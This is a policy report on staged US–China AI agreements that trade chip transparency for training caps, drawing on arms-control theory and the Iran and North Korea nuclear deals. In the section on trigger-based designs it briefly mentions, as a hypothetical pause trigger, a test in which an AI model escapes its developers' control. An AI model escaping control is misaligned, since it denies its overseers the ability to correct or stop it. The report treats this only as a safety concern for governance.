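# Staged AI agreements between leading and trailing states: trading transparency for limits on AI development

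## What a leading and a trailing AI state can offer each other

A staged AI agreement is a proposed bargain in which two states at different points in AI development exchange concessions in turn, completing each stage before starting the next. The leading state is the one ahead in the most advanced ("frontier") AI, and the trailing state is the one behind it. In most proposals they are the United States and China. Some steps are transparency concessions, which let the other side see more, such as declaring chips or admitting inspectors. Others are capability restraints, which limit what a state may build. The leader can also offer hardware. No two states have carried out such a bargain over AI, but there are proposals, some nuclear precedents and limited talks.

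### Why chips are easier to count than software

Nearly all the proposals work through compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP, and a training cap bans runs above an agreed size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By its figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a Chinese company had already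 exceeded the proposed cap by 2025.

Chips suit this purpose because they are expensive and specialised, few firms make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them at once. They also need power and cooling, and cooling equipment is visible from above. But a trained model is a file that one person can copy, and an improvement to a training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. For this reason, Scher and colleagues accept that models could keep improving under a cap. They would also restrict some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which give much weaker evidence than a count of chips.

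Since chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's.

Inspectors have to know how a large data centre is using its chips, not only how many it has. *Huawei Horinger*, a data page from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, gives the peak speed of a large Chinese site as 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed the site would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours, and at a third of that speed in a little over five. Any large data centre could therefore break the cap within hours. But the proposal would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 16 such chips would need about a year at full speed to reach the cap.

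### The gap between the United States and China

The same site, Horinger in Inner Mongolia, shows the difference in hardware most clearly. It belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis from November, estimated its capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment and from Huawei's chip sales. The estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

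China also trails in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Chinese AI companies are short of money too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined.

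But Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign cloud capacity available to them at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds the combined computing power of all the Ascend 910C chips, the main type at Horinger, that Huawei had sold by March 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a US rule that came into force on November 19 requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips abroad, so the forecast for 2027 is already in doubt.

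The distance between the two countries' best models is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But Kimi K3 did worse than the strongest American models in a test of hacking ability, completing an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack against their 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with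 US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, which does not convert into months.

By late November, estimates of the lag were rising. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a lag of up to nine months, as American companies clamped down on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Seven to nine months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag at the end of 2026. This estimate compares released models, and American companies also have unreleased ones, so the real gap may be larger.

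Today's gap in months may be the wrong number to base a bargain on, though. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. Part of China's capability was developed at home, and part comes from American models and smuggled American chips. If the American part is large, a trailing state whose rival has stopped would have less to draw on and might take longer to catch up than the current gap suggests.

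### Six concessions and who pays for them

A chip declaration states how many AI chips a country has, of what types, and where. The trailing state gives up more by making one. American companies advertise their data centres to investors, whereas ChinaTalk complains that Washington can know little about China's use of compute. Even for Horinger, which analysts have studied closely, the 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. An honest Chinese declaration would also have to include smuggled chips, which would help American officials find the smugglers.

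Giving advance notice of training runs above an agreed size requires the leading state to reveal more than the trailing one. The leader has more large runs to report, and their size and timing give clues about what its researchers expect to work next. The trailing state mostly reveals how far behind it is, although its government might well consider that a secret too.

Which state loses more from admitting inspectors depends on what they may examine. If they only count chips, the trailing state loses more, for the same reasons as with a declaration. If they examine code and training records, the leading state loses more, because it has more worth stealing. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. American companies are getting used to some outside access. *We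 Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic, which Amodei runs, to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, though admitting officials from Beijing would be a much larger step.

Monitoring devices, attached to chips or built into them, would report whether a chip is training a model or running one, so both sides could need fewer inspectors. The leader has far more chips to fit with monitors, but the trailing state probably gives up more if it uses American chips with American monitors, because it has to trust that the device has no other function, such as a remote off switch.

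The leader usually gives up more under a training cap, because it has the compute for the largest runs. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement cedes the American lead. However, their cap would still permit inference on existing models, so the leader would still have the better models when the cap took effect. A cap can also deprive the trailing state of its chance to overtake. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. China may be giving up less than that suggests. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers care less about human-level AI than about spreading AI through industry, and a cap that permits inference leaves most of that unaffected.

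The leading state can offer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes limiting how much of its lead the US gives up by tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, which would keep the American advantage fixed. Buying the chips also carries a risk for China. According to Chan, export controls spurred China to build its own chip industry, and a steady flow of American chips could weaken that effort and leave China dependent on a supplier that could cut it off.

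### The dispute over order

On the whole, disclosure is a major concession for the trailing state, while restraint and hardware are major concessions for the leader. This makes a trade possible, but it also gives each side a reason to want the other to concede first.

The leading state fears losing its lead if it stops and cannot tell whether its rival has stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A leader that stops first has about that long to detect cheating. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues for talks. A CFR article rates the Chinese government's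 willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low.

The trailing state fears that it will open its sites and the leader will carry on regardless. It cannot take the information back, and a rival can use a map of its data centres to tighten export controls or plan sabotage. This fear is reasonable, since Scher and colleagues include disrupting forbidden AI projects among their means of enforcement. Shortly before talks planned for September, a post from the state broadcaster China Central Television said that Washington must first prove that any rules bind American companies, and should investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met, since Washington has already restricted some American releases and an Illinois law will require independent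 audits from 2028. That seems generous, because the think tank itself describes the federal licensing framework as secret, so the framework can prove little to Beijing.

The same dispute arose over Amodei's essay. His plan starts with evaluators inside companies, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments, although the steps need not go strictly in order. Amodei also asks Washington to keep powerful chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw the plan as proof of an American drive for "technological hegemony", and that the policy observer Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while working to slow China down. Xiang's complaint accurately describes the plan's order.

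### Three designs

One option is to start with disclosure. Both states declare their chips and admit monitors, then adopt a training cap once each trusts the other's count. The leader can then see what the trailing state has before limiting its own training. But the trailing state makes its largest concession at the start, in return for a promise, unless the leader provides something at the same time, such as a supply of chips.

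A second design makes restraint depend on a trigger. The states agree in advance to pause if a particular finding or event occurs, such as a test in which a model escapes its developers' control, and both keep building until then. The Center for American Progress proposes starting this way, with the two governments defining a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down later. Much of the appeal is that neither state has to stop when it signs. But the leader's laboratories will probably reach the trigger first, so the agreement must provide for monitoring them especially closely, and a government about to lose its lead has a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

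Under matched steps, both sides move together, in portions small enough that neither loses much if the other cheats. It is hard to decide what counts as a match. Suppose the only sites were Horinger in China, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 in the United States, with roughly 1.1 million. If each side withdrew 50,000 from training, China would lose more than 60% of its capacity and the United States under 5%, and the American advantage would grow from about 14 to 1 to about 35 to 1. If each side withdrew half, the ratio would stay at 14 to 1 and China would still be behind. A common ceiling would close the gap, but the leader has the most reason to refuse that rule.

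## Why a bargain is split into small alternating steps

Carrying out a bargain in small, matched steps is an old idea in arms control. Economists and psychologists developed it during the Cold War while studying how two governments that distrusted each other could keep a bargain without a court to enforce it.

### Schelling's divided promise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling began his account of promises with the legal right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay. Rival governments are in roughly that position. In Schelling's view, they can still have a reason to keep a promise if cheating would destroy later agreements that they value.

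A single large exchange has no later agreements to deter cheating. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money, and the other party foresees this and won't give first. His remedy was to split the gifts into a series of small contributions. Neither party then risks more than one contribution at a time, so each can test the other's good faith at little expense and keep the other "on short tether to the finish".

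He added that parties often cannot observe the thing they care about, so they have to bargain over something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman by sales because it cannot see his effort. A training cap is such a bargain, because it limits the size of a training run instead of what the model can do.

### Osgood's opening move

One side still has to go first, and Schelling saw that proposing a bargain can make the proposer look too eager. He thought a history of small successful deals would help by giving each side a reason to expect the other to reciprocate. Rivals without that history need another way to start.

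Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in which a government takes a conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, watches the response, and takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. He told Tocsin, a Harvard student group, that stopping the arms race might require the psychology of the arms race itself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes the steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. *Unilateral Initiatives* (Horowitz, 1965) discusses forms such a step might take, including a published timetable for cutting forces to a fixed level, which invites a matching step without demanding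 one.

President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the Belfer Center links it to his 1963 initiative towards Moscow. Sarah Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, also credits the approach with moving arms control forward under George H. W. Bush. This is encouraging, but in 1963 the two governments already shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war and limiting the cost of their weapons. Osgood's method may have helped them act on that interest, but did not have to create it. Osgood seems to have become more cautious later. Bidgood notes that by 1980 his list of ten criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the state that moves first if its rival does not respond.

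### A worked exchange

Suppose that states A and B each have one concession to make. Each concession leaves the state making it 60 worse off and the other state 100 better off, so if both concede, each gains 40. But if A concedes everything first and B gives nothing back, A loses 60 and B gains 100. A can see that B would rather gain 100 than 40, so A never makes the first concession.

The states can instead split each concession into ten equal parts and take turns delivering them. With each part, the giver loses 6 and the receiver gains 10. A moves first and risks only 6. If B takes that part and stops, it gains 10 but gives up the 40 it would have gained by finishing. Each completed round leaves A 4 better off, so from the third round onwards A comes out ahead even if B then fails to reply.

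Splitting the bargain protects A only if A stops when B does. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the diplomatic process. If A behaved like that and delivered all ten parts, it would lose the full 60 despite the split. The charge is sweeping, but it need not be true of every treaty for the problem to arise, because B only has to expect A to be lenient.

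Splitting a bargain into small steps also allows small violations, which are easy to let pass. Schelling described how someone threatened with one large punishment can proceed in increments too small to trigger it. He proposed dividing the punishment too. Few would believe a donor that threatened to end all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds, but it can credibly threaten to cut the aid a little each time. In a staged AI agreement, the equivalent would be to delay a chip shipment or make the next step smaller, and to withdraw only over serious cheating.

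### The last step

Suppose the exchange reaches its tenth and last round. A has delivered its last part, and B must decide whether to reply. Replying would leave B worse off by 6, and B has nothing further to gain from A, so B doesn't reply. A expects this and withholds its own tenth part. The ninth round then becomes the last, and B has no reason to reply in that one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the exchange never begins.

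Few negotiators would carry this reasoning all the way back to the first step. But any plan with a published final stage gives one side a reason to default near the end, and the other a reason to slow down before then.

The problem eases if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after each round like those above, another follows with probability *p*. By replying, B gives up 6 now but keeps the chance of future rounds, each worth a net 4 to it. The expected value of those rounds is 4*p*/(1 − *p*), which reaches 6 when *p* is 0.6, so B does better by replying if the chance of another round is above 60%. At 80%, the future rounds are worth 16 to B, far more than the 6 it would save by cheating.

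A is also safe if B wants something outside the exchange that depends on B's good conduct, such as a trade agreement worth more than 6. Schelling suggested that adversaries who hope for a large settlement should keep some minor issues open, because they may find it hard to start talks if only the ultimate issue remains.

### When steps are irreversible

So far we have assumed that a cheated state can only refuse to give the next part of the bargain. Sometimes it could also take back earlier parts, for instance by resuming training runs it had suspended. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied the case where nothing can be taken back. In their model, two identical players each choose a level of cooperation in every round and can never lower it. A higher level leaves the player who chooses it worse off and benefits the other.

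Because cooperation cannot be reversed, neither player can backslide, which helps. But it also means that a player can punish the other only by withholding further cooperation. The players can therefore never jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold. Cooperation has to keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts, without ever quite reaching its limit.

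How far it gets depends on patience, which Lockwood and Thomas measure with a discount factor δ, the weight a player puts on a gain one round later compared with the same gain now. In the simplest version, costs and benefits are proportional to the level of cooperation. If full cooperation costs a player 60 a round and is worth 100 to the other, the players can cooperate only if δ is above 60/100, or 0.6. Below that they do nothing at all. Above it, the best path they can sustain has reached this share of full cooperation after *t* rounds:

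1 − (0.6/δ)ᵗ

With δ at 0.9, that gives 33% after one round, 56% after two and 70% after three. The first step is the largest, whereas Schelling advised starting with small deals for practice. But he was thinking of parties unsure of each other's good faith, and the players in this model know each other's costs and benefits exactly.

In other cases, cooperation stops well short of the best outcome. Suppose each extra unit of cooperation costs more than the last but is worth the same to the other player. In an example by Lockwood and Thomas, full cooperation is the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, the players begin at 40% of that level and rise gradually towards 80%, but never pass it. At 80%, another unit costs 0.8 now, and the other player's matching unit is worth 1 in the next round, or 0.8 after discounting. Beyond that point,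 the matching unit is worth less than the cost. More patient players get further, but they stop short of full cooperation as long as they discount the future at all.

Lockwood and Thomas name disarmament as a possible application, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. They also found that a little reversibility helps. It lets a cheat gain more by cutting its own cooperation, but it strengthens the punishment by more than it increases that gain. This supports Osgood's preference for reversible steps, though he wanted them mainly to protect the side that moves first.

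Their results on the order of moves bear on the dispute between Washington and Beijing over who should concede first. Players who take turns can never do better than players who move together. But in the version with proportional costs, the loss from taking turns shrinks towards zero as the players become more patient, so going first loses a player little if rounds are short.

Some irreversible steps make it harder for the state that takes them to leave the agreement. Chisik (1998) modelled trade partners that specialise and build capacity for each other's markets. The more they have invested in the relationship, the more they lose by leaving it, so cooperation starts slowly but keeps improving. A state that built its AI industry around imported chips would be in a similar position, though it would depend on its supplier much more than its supplier depended on it.

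### How much inspection a deal can bear

The bargain works only if each state can tell whether the other has delivered. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when an agreement would save both of them money, because inspectors see too much. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. They think this cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could always open its territory and prove that it is complying.

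In their model one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Let τ be the probability that the watching state detects an attempt in a given period. The other state will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within the period, *k* is what it costs, and *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. *S* is the surplus the deal creates, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The right side is the expected profit from cheating, and the left side is the expected loss, because the reward ends if the weapons appear or if the watching state catches the attempt first. The smallest τ that satisfies the inequality is the minimum transparency the deal needs, τ_min.

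If spies and satellites can reach τ_min, the states need no inspectors. Otherwise the arming state has to open up, and then there is also a maximum. Inspectors may learn where its forces are weak or how to attack a site. Past some level of openness, τ_max, the watching state would rather use that knowledge to attack or arm than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if

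τ_min ≤ τ_max

A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to expose cheating. If a deal needs a 70% chance of detection and anything above 50% would invite an attack, no level of inspection is acceptable to both states. Dividing the inspections into stages does not help, because a series of slightly more open visits would still pass 50% before reaching 70%. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their main results still hold in an extension of the model where both states can arm.

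Historical cases suggest that arms limits can fail when checking compliance would reveal too much. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and could easily be counted by spies. They failed to limit air forces, because civilian factories could switch quickly to military aircraft and only intrusive inspections would have caught this. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were.

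Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support Coe and Vaynman's reading of his motives. Their Cold War evidence is thinner on the Soviet side because fewer internal documents are available.

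The two limits can shift. In the early 1980s Washington proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators later settled for less access and devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The treaty followed in 1987. A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying could in principle protect secrets in the same way, if both states trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies.

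### Where AI fits the theory badly

The worked exchange began with a surplus, because each concession was worth more to the receiver than the giver lost by making it. A pure contest for first place would have no surplus, since a restraint that set the leader back by 60 would be worth 60 to its rival, and they would have nothing to gain by trading. A bargain over AI therefore requires both governments to believe that racing would harm them both, whether through an accident or just the expense. Splitting the bargain into smaller steps will not persuade a government that doesn't believe this.

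The parts were also equal in size, but AI concessions are not. Suppose the trailing state makes all its disclosures in the first five rounds and the leader limits its training in the last five. Halfway through, the leader has received its whole 100 and has nothing more to gain, but it still has 60 to give up. The trailing state is then as vulnerable as if it had conceded everything at once. Alternating does not solve this if one step is much larger than the rest. If a single step, such as opening its most secret site, accounts for 40 of a state's 60, the state risks 40 at that step, however finely it divides the other 20.

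Lockwood and Thomas acknowledge that their model is limited by its assumption that the players are identical. In an AI bargain, the two states would differ in how they could punish cheating as well as in size. The leader could resume training, but the trailing state could only stop making new disclosures, because it cannot take back the ones it has already made.

Some disclosures are hard to divide. A state can declare its chips one site at a time, but much of the declaration's value depends on its being complete, because a rival with 90% of the list still cannot tell whether the missing chips are enough for a secret project. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, the benefit similarly jumps when cooperation becomes complete. The players never reach full cooperation, however patient they are, because whoever took the final step would get no further cooperation in return. Where part of an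 act cannot be divided, Schelling advised attaching the threat to the preparations instead. For AI, that might mean penalising the construction of an undeclared data centre before anyone trains a model in it.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, large data centres resemble interwar battleships, and the use of the chips inside them resembles interwar aviation. A large site could switch from inference to training and break a cap within hours, so λ is high and the minimum transparency needed rises. The maximum transparency a state would accept is probably low, because of what inspectors could learn from code and training records. States should therefore find it easier to agree on a limit to how many large sites each builds than on a limit to how those sites are used.

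Finally, the stakes may grow during the exchange. Bidgood records Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which kept its word on small matters will keep it on large ones, where cheating is more tempting. The objection holds for an exchange that leads up to one decisive concession. Steady growth is less of a threat because it also makes the later rounds, which a cheat would lose, more valuable. If each round in the open-ended exchange were 20% larger than the one before, B would keep replying even if the chance of another round were only 50%. But a state that expected one more training run to give it a permanent lead would not care about losing later rounds.

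Splitting a bargain into smaller steps also makes it take longer. If inspectors needed three months to check each round, ten rounds would take two and a half years, and twenty would take five. In the model, the disadvantage of small steps disappears as rounds become shorter, but in practice each round must last at least as long as it takes to check. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American lead would last about six months if the US paused. To fit ten rounds into that time, inspectors would have to finish each one in about 18 days.

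## Step-for-step nuclear bargains with Iran and North Korea

Two nuclear bargains, with North Korea from 2005 and with Iran from 2013, exchanged inspections, restraint and rewards step by step, but both ran late. North Korea had 60 days to complete its first stage and took five months. Negotiators planned six months for Iran's first stage, which lasted two years. A state seven to nine months ahead in AI could lose its whole lead if it paused for a stage that overran as Iran's did.

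### The interim deal with Iran

Natural uranium contains less than 1% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Power stations typically need uranium enriched to 3–5% and bombs need about 90%, but most of the work of reaching 90% is already done by the time uranium reaches 20%. By 2013 Iran was enriching to 20%, officially for a research reactor.

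In November of that year, Iran reached an interim deal with the E3/EU+3 (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, together with the EU). Under their *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, agreed to dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20% and keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel, and installed no more centrifuges. It also froze work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, gained daily access to the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

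In return, Iran received limited sanctions relief. The White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) valued the relief at about $7 billion, while Iran still could not access most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign exchange holdings. Iran would receive $4.2 billion of the relief in instalments "if, and as" it kept its commitments, much as Schelling advised. The parties extended the deal three times. In its closing report, the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at any declared site since the deal took effect in January 2014.

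### What Iran had to finish before sanctions ended

The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. The E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Annex V* set the order of steps. From Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, Iran dismantled equipment while the EU and the United States prepared legal acts to end or waive their sanctions, effective only on Implementation Day. In *Resolution 2231* (2015), the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified Iran's work, and that report would bring the relief into force. On paper the two sides moved simultaneously. Iran did the physical work first, but by then the other side had committed itself to a list of sanctions relief and a date for it.

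The list had eleven headings and required Iran, among other things, to remove the Arak reactor's core vessel and fill it with concrete, clear all nuclear material from Fordow, and move its surplus centrifuges to a monitored storage hall. Iran also had to give inspectors an inventory of its rotor tubes, the spinning parts of centrifuges, so that the inspectors could count and number the tubes. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had completed every item on 16 January 2016, 90 days after Adoption Day, and the sanctions relief took effect the same day.

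The figures for Iran's position before the deal come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* is the source for the estimates of breakout time, which here means how long Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

| | Autumn 2015 | 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
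| Centrifuges installed at Natanz (main plant) | 16,428 | at most 5,060 |
| Centrifuges installed at Fordow | 2,710 | at most 1,044 |
| Enriched uranium hexafluoride | 8,305.6 kg, up to 5% | at most 300 kg, up to 3.67% |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | a year or more |

Iran therefore took out about 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total. It removed more than 4,500 of them in the first four weeks.

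The list covered only what Iran had declared. In November 2015 the IAEA could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. Its director general had visited a building at the Parchin military site that September and found it recently renovated and empty of equipment. The agreement allowed sanctions relief before this question was resolved, leaving it to a later stage called Transition Day. That stage would begin when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, or after eight years if it had not yet done so.

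### The American exit and Iran's response

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions in two rounds, in August and November. Sanctions relief, the reward to Iran, was therefore the first step to be undone. It was also the easiest to undo, because the agreement had put off any repeal of the American sanctions laws until Transition Day. Until then the United States had only waived them, and a president could end the waivers without asking Congress.

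Iran kept to the main limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them in stages about 60 days apart, which gave European governments time to make up for its lost oil and banking income. In July it exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and then the 3.67% enrichment limit. It dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers. This was Osgood's method in reverse, but the pauses achieved nothing because Europe could not offset the American sanctions.

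By December 2020, 17 months after Iran's first breach, breakout time had fallen to about three or four months, roughly back to where it started, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). Iran then went well past that point. It resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April, and in early 2023 a Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put breakout time at about 12 days. Much of this change came from advanced centrifuges. Iran had kept testing a few of them under the agreement and learned more after it dropped the limits, and no later deal could undo what it had learned.

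Inspections continued for years after Iran first broke the agreement's limits. Iran accepted the agreement's additional inspections until February 2021, 19 months after it exceeded the uranium limit, and inspectors kept visiting declared enrichment sites until June 2025. They could report most breaches soon after they happened, so Iran gained little from surprise, but the reports could not restore the limits. When Iran stopped sharing its records of centrifuge production in 2021, the IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of what exists and where. Later visits cannot fully repair that gap, because inspectors do not know what Iran made during it.

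### War and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the attack nine days later. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to prepare the way for the attack, and parliament voted to suspend cooperation. Their accusation reflects the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspection makes a state easier to attack.

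UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure the negotiators had designed for this purpose. Any participant in the agreement could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously in breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. It worked as written, but by then Iran had been outside the agreement's limits for six years. Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

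A second war began on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that put the steps in a different order from the 2015 deal. It waived sanctions at once and let Iran sell oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), but it left the nuclear terms for 60 days of talks. American officials presented the memorandum as a promise to dilute Iran's highly enriched uranium. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) describes weaker wording, under which Iran would discuss a mechanism, with dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum. The period for talks expired on 17 August without a deal.

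Even a firm promise would have been hard to check. The last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). If Iran diluted 300 kg in front of inspectors, they could not tell whether it had kept 140 kg or nothing, since some of the material may lie under rubble. By November 2026 the IAEA had not returned to the bombed sites. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). It is now asking Iran for "incremental steps" back to inspection (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

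In early December the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and an American naval blockade was in place. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks.

### North Korea and "action for action"

In September 2005 North Korea agreed with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia to give up its nuclear weapons programme in steps, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". The principle did not specify what counted as an action or who had to act next. Days before the agreement, the US Treasury had named a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, as a money-laundering concern, and the bank froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea boycotted the talks over this and tested its first nuclear device in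 October 2006.

A new plan in February 2007 gave North Korea 60 days to shut down its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. North Korea waited until its frozen money was returned, then closed the site in July while IAEA inspectors monitored the shutdown. In October it agreed to disable three facilities there by the end of the year: the reactor, the fuel fabrication plant, and the reprocessing plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. It also agreed to hand over a complete declaration of its nuclear programmes. In return, the other states promised fuel and equipment worth another 950,000 tonnes of oil, and the United States agreed to move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

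To disable the facilities, North Korean crews cut pipes, removed equipment and began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor while American experts watched. The work was meant to ensure that restoring the site would take around a year. When fuel deliveries to North Korea ran late, it unloaded fewer rods a day. This slowdown was a small penalty in proportion to the delay, and the process continued.

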